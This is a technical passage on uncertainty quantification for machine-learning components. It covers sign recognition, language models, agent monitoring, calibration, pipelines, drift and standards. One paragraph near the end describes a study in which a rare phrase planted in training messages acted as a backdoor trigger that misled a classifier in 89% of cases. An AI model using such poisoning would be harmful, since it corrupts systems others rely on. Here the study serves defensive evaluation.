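Suppose a supplier delivers the recogniser as a finished product that returns a sign and its softmax scores. The developers have the 10,000 labelled images from the invented data set, and the car's speed controller will use the uncertainty estimate.

All three sources of uncertainty matter, because the recogniser may confuse similar signs, receive poor images or be taken across a border. Without access to the network, the developers cannot use ensembles, dropout sampling or activation probes. The 200 labelled failures are enough for a small decision tree, but probably too few for an error predictor that learns from pixels. At 30 images per second, the recogniser and the estimator together have 33 milliseconds per image. The controller acts on a single reading, so it needs an upper bound on the uncertainty.

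These answers suggest using a GPS check for scope and a decision tree for rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. The tree can also use the largest softmax score as a factor, which may separate doubtful readings in clear daylight from the rest. The developers should keep this factor only if it improves the estimates on fresh images, since every extra split raises the bounds.

In *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Kulaga suggests conformal prediction or test-time augmentation for models that developers cannot retrain. Test-time augmentation means running the component on several slightly altered copies of an input and measuring how much the answers differ. With five copies of each image, the recogniser would have to process 150 images per second, so the method would need to be clearly better than the softmax score to justify the extra computation.

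A company that uses the same recogniser to update road maps may need only a ranking of the readings by softmax score, if its staff check the most doubtful ones by hand.

### The procedure applied to a language model behind an interface

Developers who can reach a language model only through an online interface see its text and perhaps its token probabilities, but not its activations. They can still estimate its uncertainty from its stated confidence, the agreement between repeated samples, features of the question and a second model that checks the answer. Estimating a model's uncertainty without seeing inside it is an older idea than today's language models. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) adds uncertainty scores to the predictions of a black-box model, such as one offered as an online service, and rejects the most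 uncertain ones.

The assistant may lack a fact (model fit), misunderstand an ambiguous question (input quality) or receive a question about events after its training data ends (scope compliance). Suppose the developers have 2,000 hand-labelled answers, 300 of them wrong, and want the assistant to pass a question to a person if the risk of error exceeds 10%. This rule requires a calibrated probability of error.

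A sensible start is a logistic regression on the model's stated confidence, the subject of the question and the length of the answer. Repeated samples would use more compute, although the developers could request them in parallel to limit the delay. The samples are worth using only if agreement between them improves the estimates. With thousands of labelled failures, the developers could also train a separate error predictor.

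Suppose the developers keep 500 of the labelled answers for testing, including 75 wrong ones. The estimator accepts 300 answers, of which 12 are wrong, and passes the other 200 questions to a person. The failure rate among accepted answers is 4%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 6.4%, so the overall rate is within the limit. But if 60 of the accepted answers concern law and 9 of those are wrong, the failure rate for legal questions is 15%. The developers would have to recalibrate the estimates for legal questions or pass more of them to a person.

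### Combining scope with the error rate inside it

The GPS check and the decision tree give the speed controller two numbers, but it needs one. The bound for untested conditions, which treats every output outside the intended scope as a failure, can also combine the estimates for a single image. If *s* is the probability that the recogniser is outside its scope and *q* the probability of a failure inside it, the total uncertainty is

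*u* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

Suppose the car is near a border and its GPS reading leaves a 10% chance that it has left Germany. It is raining, and the tree's bound for rain or darkness is 5.9%. The total uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.059 = 0.153, or 15.3%.

The rule comes from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. It is equivalent to 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*), which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.941 = 0.153. Multiplying the terms does not assume that the two risks are independent, because *q* is defined only for cases inside the scope. For a car in New York, *s* is 1, so the rule gives 100%, which matches the uncertainty wrapper's estimate.

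Near the border, most of the risk comes from uncertainty about the position. Even in clear daylight, with a bound of 0.65%, the total would be 10.6%. If a better position reading lowered *s* to 0.1%, the total in rain would fall to 6.0%.

The 15.3% total is conservative if outputs outside the scope can still be correct. If only 20% of them were wrong, the total would be 7.3%, but the developers have no test results to support that 20%. Combining the bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence. If *s* and *q* are both 95% upper bounds, the total is guaranteed only at 90% confidence, because either bound could be too low. Using 97.5% bounds for both restores 95% for the total.

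### How the parts share a safety target

The same paper extends the rule to a complete safety target. In its example, a car must stop at stop signs, and the probability that the recogniser misses a sign without any warning must be at most 0.2%, at 99.99% confidence. Let *d* be the share of missed signs that an uncertainty estimator detects in operation, and *g* the share of uses outside the scope that a scope check detects. The probability of an undetected failure is then at most

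*q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) + *s*(1 − *g*).

The paper writes 1 − *s* − *d* instead of (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), which makes no practical difference when *s* is small. It assumes that 0.05% of uses are outside the scope. The estimator detects 85 of about 200 missed signs, which supports a *d* of only 30% at 99.99% confidence. A GPS check detects 99% of cases where the car has left Germany. These cases make up half of all uses outside the scope, so the check detects 49.5% of those uses (*g*).

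The table shows how high the upper bound on *q* from testing can be while still meeting the target. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that each wrong label hides a missed sign.

| What the safety argument includes | Allowed bound, correct labels | Allowed bound, 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
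| Plus detection of missed signs | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With testing alone, the recogniser has to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images, or fewer than 64 if 0.1% of the labels may be wrong. Allowing for wrong labels lowers the permitted number of misses by as much as the estimator and the GPS check together raise it. Rechecking labels may therefore be a cheaper way to meet the target than improving the estimator.

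The paper advises against giving *g* a value for statistical monitors such as SafeML. Developers can measure how often such a monitor raises a false alarm inside the scope, but no test set can represent everything outside it. By contrast, developers can test a GPS check in known places. The paper still recommends statistical monitors as a last line of defence.

### When two estimators react to the same cause

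The combination rule counts some failures twice if *q* already includes cases from outside the scope. Suppose the developers fit the tree on data in which 10% of the images come from abroad and label them all as failures. The tree then returns 15.3% in rain instead of 5.9%. Adding the 10% again gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.153, or 23.8%.

Double counting can also happen when a scope monitor and the tree both react to dirt. Suppose a monitor that checks image properties flags images from a dirty lens as unfamiliar and returns *s* = 30%, while the tree returns its bound of 41%. The rule combines these into 59%, although the recogniser misreads only 35% of such images. The developers can avoid this by assigning each cause to one estimator. The tree should handle dirt, because they have labelled images of it. The scope check should cover the country and any conditions for which they have no labelled images,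 such as snow.

Unnecessary braking is a smaller problem than false reassurance, which can result if developers treat two estimates as independent evidence. If *a* and *b* are the estimates, *p* is the average failure rate and odds(*x*) = *x*/(1 − *x*), the formula for independent evidence is

odds(*u*) = odds(*a*) × odds(*b*) / odds(*p*).

Suppose the average failure rate is 2%, and the tree and an image monitor both detect only whether the conditions are clear, so the second estimator adds no information to the first. In clear daylight, each correctly estimates the failure rate at 0.5%, but the formula combines the two estimates into 0.12%, about a quarter of the true rate. With a dirty lens, each correctly estimates 35%, but the formula combines them into 93%.

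Taking the higher of two calibrated estimates avoids this error. If both estimators give 0.5%, or both give 35%, the estimate stays the same. On average this method does not understate the risk, but it is often too cautious when the estimators differ. Rejecting an output whenever any one monitor raises an alarm has a similar drawback. In the runway study, three monitors combined this way rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

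### Fitting one model on several scores

With enough labelled failures, developers can let the data determine how much the estimators overlap. They use the scores as inputs to a further model, such as a logistic regression:

ln odds(*u*) = *c* + *w*₁ ln odds(*a*) + *w*₂ ln odds(*b*).

If *a* and *b* are always equal and calibrated, the best fit has *c* = 0 and weights that add up to 1. The combined estimate is then correct, at 0.5% in clear daylight and 35% with a dirty lens. If each estimator detects failures that the other misses, both can have large weights. For example, Staliūnaitė and colleagues' error predictor worked better with six uncertainty measures than with semantic entropy alone. Developers can fit scores from the successive steps of an AI agent in the same way.

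A fitted model cannot learn the effect of an input that never varies in its training data. If all 10,000 images come from Germany, the GPS check returns "inside" every time, and the regression cannot estimate a weight for it. The combination rule, however, does not need failure labels from abroad.

The two methods therefore work well together. Developers can fit one model on all the scores that matter inside the scope, calibrate it to get *q*, and use the rule to add *s*. The wrapper in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* divides the work in a similar way.

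### What standards ask for

The most specific document so far is DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence – Uncertainty quantification in machine learning*, which the German standards body DIN published in March 2024. The German company IABG initiated it, and a consortium developed it. The document is free and covers machine learning in fields from medicine to finance.

DIN SPEC 92005 distinguishes probabilistic models, such as Gaussian processes, from methods for quantifying uncertainty, and divides the methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. Wrappers and conformal prediction are model-agnostic because they work with any component, while dropout sampling is model-specific because it requires a neural network with dropout.

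Its requirements and recommendations come under twelve headings:

- system dependencies and system integration;
- situation awareness;
- the sources of uncertainty, and the factors that influence it;
- separation of concerns, and agnosticism;
- statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence;
- whether people can understand the results, and whether they can understand the method.

An uncertainty wrapper fits this list well, as expected, since Fraunhofer IESE helped write the document. An activation probe, even a well-calibrated one, is harder to explain to a user and depends on one particular model. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends SafeML to quantum machine learning, states that SafeML is one of the few techniques the document cites.

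DIN SPEC 92005 does not specify the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area, or for assistance systems. A car maker that follows it still has to derive its own limit, such as the 0.2% for missed stop signs, from a safety analysis.

An international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. BSI's proposal for it, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, explains that existing standards on safety, robustness and risk management do not treat uncertainty in detail. The specification's planned clauses follow the same order as those of the German DIN SPEC 92005, from terminology through applications and approaches to requirements, so the German document is probably the best available guide to its contents. It is meant to cover AI systems in general and all stages of their life cycle.

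The committee registered ISO/IEC TS 25223 as a project on August 6, 2024. In June 2026, its entry still listed it at stage 20.00, meaning a new project in the committee's work programme. Developers therefore have no published international requirements to follow yet. According to DIN, a joint working group on functional safety and AI is responsible for the project. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project, funded by the German government, that supports the work.

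### What an assessor should find documented

An assessor needs enough information to repeat the reasoning from the definition of failure to the system's response. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) treats uncertainty as a separate risk area. It begins with a risk analysis, then sets criteria, then covers measures for the data, the component, the surrounding system and its operation, and ends with an overall assessment.

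The record should also include the test conditions. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes certificates that give a measurement with the conditions it was made under, including the kinds of disturbance used to test robustness. For the sign recogniser, this means stating whether the rain in the test images was real or added by software.

The table gives an example of such a record, with invented entries.

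| What to document | Entry for the sign recogniser |
|---|---|
| Failure and unit | Any misread sign, one image per sign |
| Intended scope | Public roads in Germany |
| Sources and estimators | Rain, darkness and dirt: decision tree. Country: GPS check |
| Known gaps | Stickers on signs, snow |
| Data | Separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing; a second person rechecked 1,000 labels |
| Results | Failures, total cases and upper bound for each condition, with the confidence level |
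| Combination | *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*, with no factor used in both parts |
| Acceptance criterion | Overconfidence below 0.0001 in rain or darkness |
| Response | Above 10%, the car ignores the reading and uses the speed limit from its map |

The entry on known gaps deserves particular attention because good calibration results elsewhere in the record would not show that the tree does not account for stickers. If the assessor considers stickers common enough to matter, the developers have to collect labelled images of them or show that another part of the car, such as the map, would detect the error.

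## Estimates over sequences, chains and changing conditions

A system that receives an uncertainty estimate has to decide whether to use the output, reject it or hand the case to a person. This decision depends on the consequences of each option as well as on the estimate. It gets harder when a component produces many outputs about the same object, when several components work in a chain, or when conditions change after calibration.

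### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let *c*_F be the cost of acting on a failed output and *c*_R the cost of refusing a correct one. At an uncertainty of *u*, using the output has an expected cost of *u* *c*_F, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *u*)*c*_R. Using it is therefore cheaper if

*u* < *c*_R / (*c*_F + *c*_R).

Suppose acting on a misread sign does 30 times as much harm as ignoring a correct reading. The threshold is then 1/31, or 3.2%. In the invented data set, the recogniser's failure rate is 0.5% in clear daylight, 5% in rain or darkness and 35% with a dirty lens, so the car should use only the readings from clear daylight. The table gives the total harm for all 10,000 images, counting each ignored correct reading as 1.

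| Readings the car ignores | Misread signs it acts on | Correct readings it ignores | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Dirty lens | 130 | 130 | 4,030 |
| Dirty lens, rain or darkness | 40 | 1,840 | 3,040 |
| All | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

If a misread sign cost only 10 times as much, the threshold would be 9.1%, and ignoring only the dirty-lens readings would be cheapest.

A threshold based on costs requires calibrated estimates. An estimator that halves every risk ranks the images as well as a calibrated one, but it returns 2.5% instead of 5% for rain or darkness. The car would then use those readings, and the total cost would rise from 3,040 to 4,030.

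Handing a case to a person usually costs the same whether or not the output was correct. If a review costs $4 and a wrong answer costs $40, an assistant should hand over questions with an uncertainty above 4/40, or 10%. If the reviewer gets 3% of such questions wrong, handing one over costs $4 + 0.03 × $40 = $5.20 on average, and the threshold rises to 13%.

Some harms, such as injuries, are hard to express as a number. Developers can instead limit the failure rate among accepted outputs or the share of correct outputs that the system refuses, then use labelled cases to find a threshold that meets the limit.

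### Repeated outputs about one object

A car photographs a sign several times as it approaches, and each image may have its own uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that every reading is wrong, but only if the errors are independent. For two images with the same failure probability *p* and a correlation *r* between their failures, the probability that both fail is

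*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If the probability *p* of each error is 5%, the probability of two errors occurring together is 0.25% when they are independent, but 1.7% when their correlation is 0.3. A branch in front of the sign could easily cause such a correlation.

Groß and colleagues extended the uncertainty wrapper to handle series of images. Their system stores the readings and uncertainties for the current sign and clears them when the car starts tracking a new one. It takes a majority vote over the readings so far, and the latest reading decides ties. A second decision tree then estimates the uncertainty of the majority reading from the image conditions and four features of the series:

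- the share of readings that agree with the majority;
- the number of readings;
- the number of different signs among the readings;
- the sum of the certainties (one minus the uncertainty) of the readings that agree.

Suppose four of five readings are 60 km/h, with certainties of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, and the fifth is 80 km/h. The features are then 0.8, 5, 2 and 3.78. The researchers calibrated this tree the same way as the original wrapper, but on series of ten images.

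Voting alone reduced the share of misread signs from 7.9% to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The table compares estimates of the remaining uncertainty. A perfectly calibrated constant estimate would have had a Brier score of 0.0526.

| Estimate for the majority reading | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
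| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper for series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The wrapper for series improved on the constant by 32%, while the next best method improved by only 9%. Choosing the lowest estimate tends to select images whose uncertainty the wrapper has underestimated. Choosing the highest is safe but so cautious that a constant would have scored better. In 66% of cases, the new wrapper gave its lowest estimate, 0.72%, well below the 3.2% threshold in the cost example.

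Two of the four features, the share of agreeing readings and the sum of their certainties, were enough to reach the best score. As with the original wrapper, the true confidence in the bounds is probably below 99.9%, because a leaf with 200 calibration cases could have drawn them from as few as 20 series.

### Monitoring the steps of an agent

A language-model agent completes a task in steps, for example by writing code or calling tools. Checking every step separately can cause many false alarms. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly interrupting each step, it will interrupt 39% of successful 50-step runs. An interruption may also fail to help, or even harm a run that would have succeeded.

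Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured these effects directly. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks involved operating simulated apps, doing household chores in a text-based world and shopping in a simulated online store. The researchers then restarted each run after every step except the last and tried four kinds of correction:

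- a prompt to reflect on the goal;
- feedback from a critic;
- a next action written by a stronger model;
- advice based on notes about past failures.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, and the change in the final score showed how much each correction had helped.

They also calculated 14 uncertainty scores for every step from the model's token probabilities. A classifier that used all 14 scores distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen on the app tasks. However, the scores that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step where a correction would help. One of the scores was P(True), the probability the model gives to its own output being correct. For Qwen, its AUROC for detecting failing runs was 0.44, which is below chance, yet it was the most consistent guide to where a correction would help. Even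 P(True) was a weak guide, since its ranking of the steps had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by measured gain from the advice.

The best step to correct is often not the one that contains the error. In runs that a correction could save, corrections helped most in the middle of the run, although the first error a judge identified was typically in the last third. Correcting a step judged wrong helped less than correcting one judged right.

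Li and colleagues therefore trained their monitor to predict the gain from a correction at each step, using the 14 scores and the step number. They set its alarm threshold as follows:

1. For each successful training run, predict the gain at every step with a model fitted on other runs, and keep the highest prediction.
2. Choose the share *α* of successful runs that the monitor may interrupt.
3. Set the threshold so that a share *α* of the highest predictions exceed it.

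With 200 successful runs and an *α* of 10%, the highest prediction in a run exceeds the threshold in 20 of them. Using one value per run prevents false alarms from adding up over its steps. The researchers chose the *α* between 5% and 30% that gave the best final score on the training runs. The false-alarm limit is not guaranteed to hold on new runs, partly because they refitted the final monitor on all the training data.

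The monitor can interrupt a run at the first step above the threshold, or wait until the run ends and return to the step with the highest predicted gain. The table gives the results with advice based on past failures, in percent of each benchmark's own score.

| Tasks | Agent | No correction | Correction during the run | Correction after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
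| Apps | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Household | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Household | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain was 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen's household tasks. The monitor beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. Restarting a failed run can also turn it into a success by chance. After the researchers subtracted this effect, the monitor was still the best in 10 comparisons.

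Limiting the interruptions was important, because correcting every run once lowered Qwen's score on the app tasks by 9.9 points. The training target mattered too. When the monitor was trained to predict failure instead of gain, correction after the run raised Gemma's score on the app tasks only to 69.3, barely more than without correction.

The method takes a lot of work to set up, because developers have to rerun each agent from every step to collect the training data. It also requires token probabilities. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for them, since Gemma's stated confidence was 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

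### Passing an estimate to another component

Errors in one component can also distort the results of the next. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) analyses a chain in which a classifier finds vulnerable code, a second tool repairs it and the classifier checks the result. If the classifier finds a share *d* of the vulnerable programs and the tool repairs a share *f* of those, the chain repairs only a share *d* × *f* of all the vulnerable programs.

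Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable programs, *d* is 80% and *f* is 70%. The classifier finds 800 programs and the tool repairs 560 of them. If the final check detects 80% of the 240 failed repairs, it misses 48. The chain appears to have repaired 608 of 800 programs, or 76%, but it has repaired 560 of the 1,000 vulnerable ones, or 56%. If the developers know only that *d* is between 70% and 90%, the true share could be from 49% to 63%.

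A later component can also use an earlier one's uncertainty estimate to make a better decision. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* examines this for a system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores over time to decide whether a detected object is real.

The simplest of the trackers that use these scores converts each confidence *c* into the ratio *c*/(1 − *c*) and multiplies the ratios. Three detections at 90% confidence give 9³ = 729. If the correct confidence is 70%, the result should be about 13, even before allowing for dependence between the images. Two other trackers use the average and variance of recent scores, and use earlier data to interpret them. Poor detector calibration affected these trackers much less, so a better tracker can partly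 compensate for a badly calibrated detector.

Developers can use this relationship to work out how well calibrated the detector has to be. If *l* is the detector's calibration error for an object, and at most a share *α* of objects may lead to a system failure, the requirement is

Σ P(system failure | *l*) P(*l*) < *α*.

Suppose a tracker fails on 5% of objects with well-calibrated scores and 40% of objects with poorly calibrated ones. The overall failure rate stays below 10% only if fewer than about 14% of objects have poorly calibrated scores. If a better tracker fails on only 15% of the poorly calibrated ones, the limit rises to 50%.

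The effect of an estimate also depends on how the next component responds to it. The same paper tested two planners for a self-driving car that receive a forecast of another vehicle's path and the forecast's uncertainty. One planner keeps further away from the other vehicle as uncertainty rises, which made the car safer but its driving worse overall. The other gives more weight to staying in its lane, and generally worked best at a medium uncertainty of about 0.5.

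An estimate can also lose its meaning on the way to the next component, even if it was well calibrated at the start. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe three ways this happens:

- **Semantic drift** is a change in what the number means. For example, a program may convert a wrapper's upper bound of 5.9% into "94.1% confidence", and the next component may treat this cautious limit as a best estimate.
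- **Object drift** is a change in what the number is about. An assistant's search module may be 95% certain that it found the right document, and a later component may read this as 95% certainty that the answer is correct.
- **Role mismatch** is a use that the number does not support, such as applying a 10% threshold to a score that developers have tested only for ranking.

Xia and colleagues recommend treating uncertainty as part of the interface between components. For the sign recogniser, each estimate could come with the definition of failure, the unit (one image or one sign), the confidence level of the bound, the model version and the decisions for which the developers have tested the estimate. More detailed estimates, such as probability intervals, are harder to pass on because the next component may accept only a single number.

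### Monitoring without labels

An estimate that was calibrated at launch can become wrong when conditions change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. For a sign recogniser, an increase in images taken through a dirty lens is data drift, and a country giving an existing sign a new meaning is concept drift. In the second case the images look the same as before, so a monitor that receives only the inputs and the recogniser's confidence cannot detect the change.

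Correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so developers monitor drift in the inputs or outputs as a substitute for the error rate. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested such a monitor on messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. They trained a classifier on 4,000 messages from January 2026 to predict whether a message would be in the most forwarded third or the least forwarded third.

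The paper describes the monitor as combining input drift, changes in the model's explanations and predictive uncertainty. However, it labels the monthly values as predictive uncertainty alone, which is the average of one minus the highest class probability. The table also shows the coverage of conformal prediction sets calibrated on January messages, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Month | Monitor | True error rate | Conformal coverage |
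|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 95.3% |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 89.1% |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 86.6% |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 83.2% |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 81.0% |

From January to May, the error rate rose by 21 percentage points, but the monitor's score rose by only 0.03. Read as a probability, the score overstated the risk by 8 percentage points in January and understated it by 10 in May. From March to May, the score fell slightly while the error rate kept rising.

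The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between the monitor and the error rate. This number depends only on the order of the months, so even a monitor that rose from 0.2120 to 0.2124 could have had a perfect correlation of 1. It is also weak evidence of any relationship, because five months in random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.60 in 17.5% of cases. For a similar classifier of Reddit posts, the correlation over five years was 0.90, but the monitor rose only from 0.241 to 0.268 while the error rate rose from 0.153 to 0.345.

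The January error rate may be too low, because some test messages appear to have also been in the training set. Conformal coverage in January should have been about 90% regardless of the number of training messages, but it rose from 90.6% with 300 messages to 95.3% with 4,000. The monitor still looks poor without January, because its output rose by 0.01 from February to May while the error rate rose by 0.106.

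The monitor was more useful for choosing which messages to leave unanswered. Answering only the 70% of messages with the lowest estimated risk reduced the Telegram error rate from 29% to 23%, and answering only half reduced it to 19%. Label-free monitors can therefore help rank outputs or prompt an investigation, but developers still need labels to measure the error rate.

### Fresh labels and calibration tests

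Developers can check calibration regularly with a random sample of recent outputs. The sample should include outputs that the system refused, since otherwise nobody will notice if the component gets better at those cases.

The simplest test compares the number of failures with the sum of the estimates. If the estimates are correct and the cases are independent, the difference divided by its standard deviation is

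*z* = (Σ*y*ᵢ − Σ*u*ᵢ) / √(Σ*u*ᵢ(1 − *u*ᵢ)),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output. Suppose a winter sample contains 500 images from clear daylight, 400 from rain or darkness and 100 taken through a dirty lens. The estimates of 0.5%, 5% and 35% predict 57.5 failures, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If the developers find 80 failures, *z* is 3.4, which is strong evidence that the estimates are too low.

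They should also test each condition separately. If there are 10 failures in clear daylight, 15 in rain or darkness and 32 with a dirty lens, the total of 57 matches the prediction. But the estimates predict only 2.5 failures in clear daylight, and if they were correct, the chance of 10 or more would be about 0.03%.

The sample size determines how soon developers notice a change. Suppose they label 500 outputs a month, expect a failure rate of 2% and investigate if they find 16 or more failures. If the rate doubles to 4%, they have about an 85% chance of noticing in the first month. If nothing has changed, they will still investigate in about 5% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 50%. They can confirm an alarm with a second sample before changing anything.

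If the estimator still ranks failures well after conditions change, the developers may only need to refit the leaf rates or the temperature. If it doesn't, they have to refit the estimator itself, perhaps with additional observations. Either way, they need separate labels to test the result.

Newly labelled data can reveal a problem only if the sample contains its cause. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training messages, so the classifier learned to associate it with heavy forwarding. At the strongest setting, adding the phrase to other messages misled the classifier in 89% of cases, but conformal coverage on messages without the phrase stayed at about 90%.

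### Conformal methods that adapt over time

Coverage fell on the Telegram messages because they no longer resembled the calibration set. If only the mix of conditions has changed, developers can reweight the calibration cases without new labels, as they can with test results. For example, if the share of images taken through a dirty lens rises from 2% to 10%, each such image in the calibration set gets a weight of 5. Reweighting does not help with concept drift.

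Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the allowed error rate after each labelled case. If *α* is the target error rate and *α*ₜ the rate used to build the set for case *t*, the next rate is

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and *γ* is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and a *γ* of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss, which is a coverage of 90%.

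This works even if the cases do not come from a fixed distribution. Adding up the adjustments over *T* cases shows that the average error rate differs from *α* by exactly |*α*_{T+1} − *α*₁| / (*γT*). If *α*ₜ falls to 0 or below, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss. If it reaches 1, the set is empty and always misses. The allowed rate *α*ₜ therefore cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, and the difference from the target shrinks as *T* grows. With *α*₁ = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.01, the difference is at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

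A larger *γ* makes the method react faster but makes the set sizes less stable. The guarantee covers only the average over time, not each condition. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A company can count how often people forward a message within a few days, but a car may never receive the correct answer for a sign it misread.

### Recalibrating after a model update

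Developers also have to recalibrate the estimates when they update the component, even if the new version is better. Suppose an update lowers the sign recogniser's failure rate to 0.1% in clear daylight and 1.2% in rain or darkness but leaves it at 35% with a dirty lens. With the old estimates and the 3.2% threshold, the car would still ignore readings in rain or darkness, and the total cost would be about 2,150 per 10,000 images. With new estimates, it would use those readings, and the cost would fall to about 1,030.

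The old failure labels describe the old version, but the developers can run the new version on the stored inputs and compare its outputs with the reference answers. For a language model, they can keep the labels for unchanged answers and judge only the rest. They should also refit activation probes, because an update changes the internal values that the probes use.

An online service may update its model without notice. Developers who depend on the service can ask it the same questions every day and check for a new version when the answers change more than they usually do between runs.
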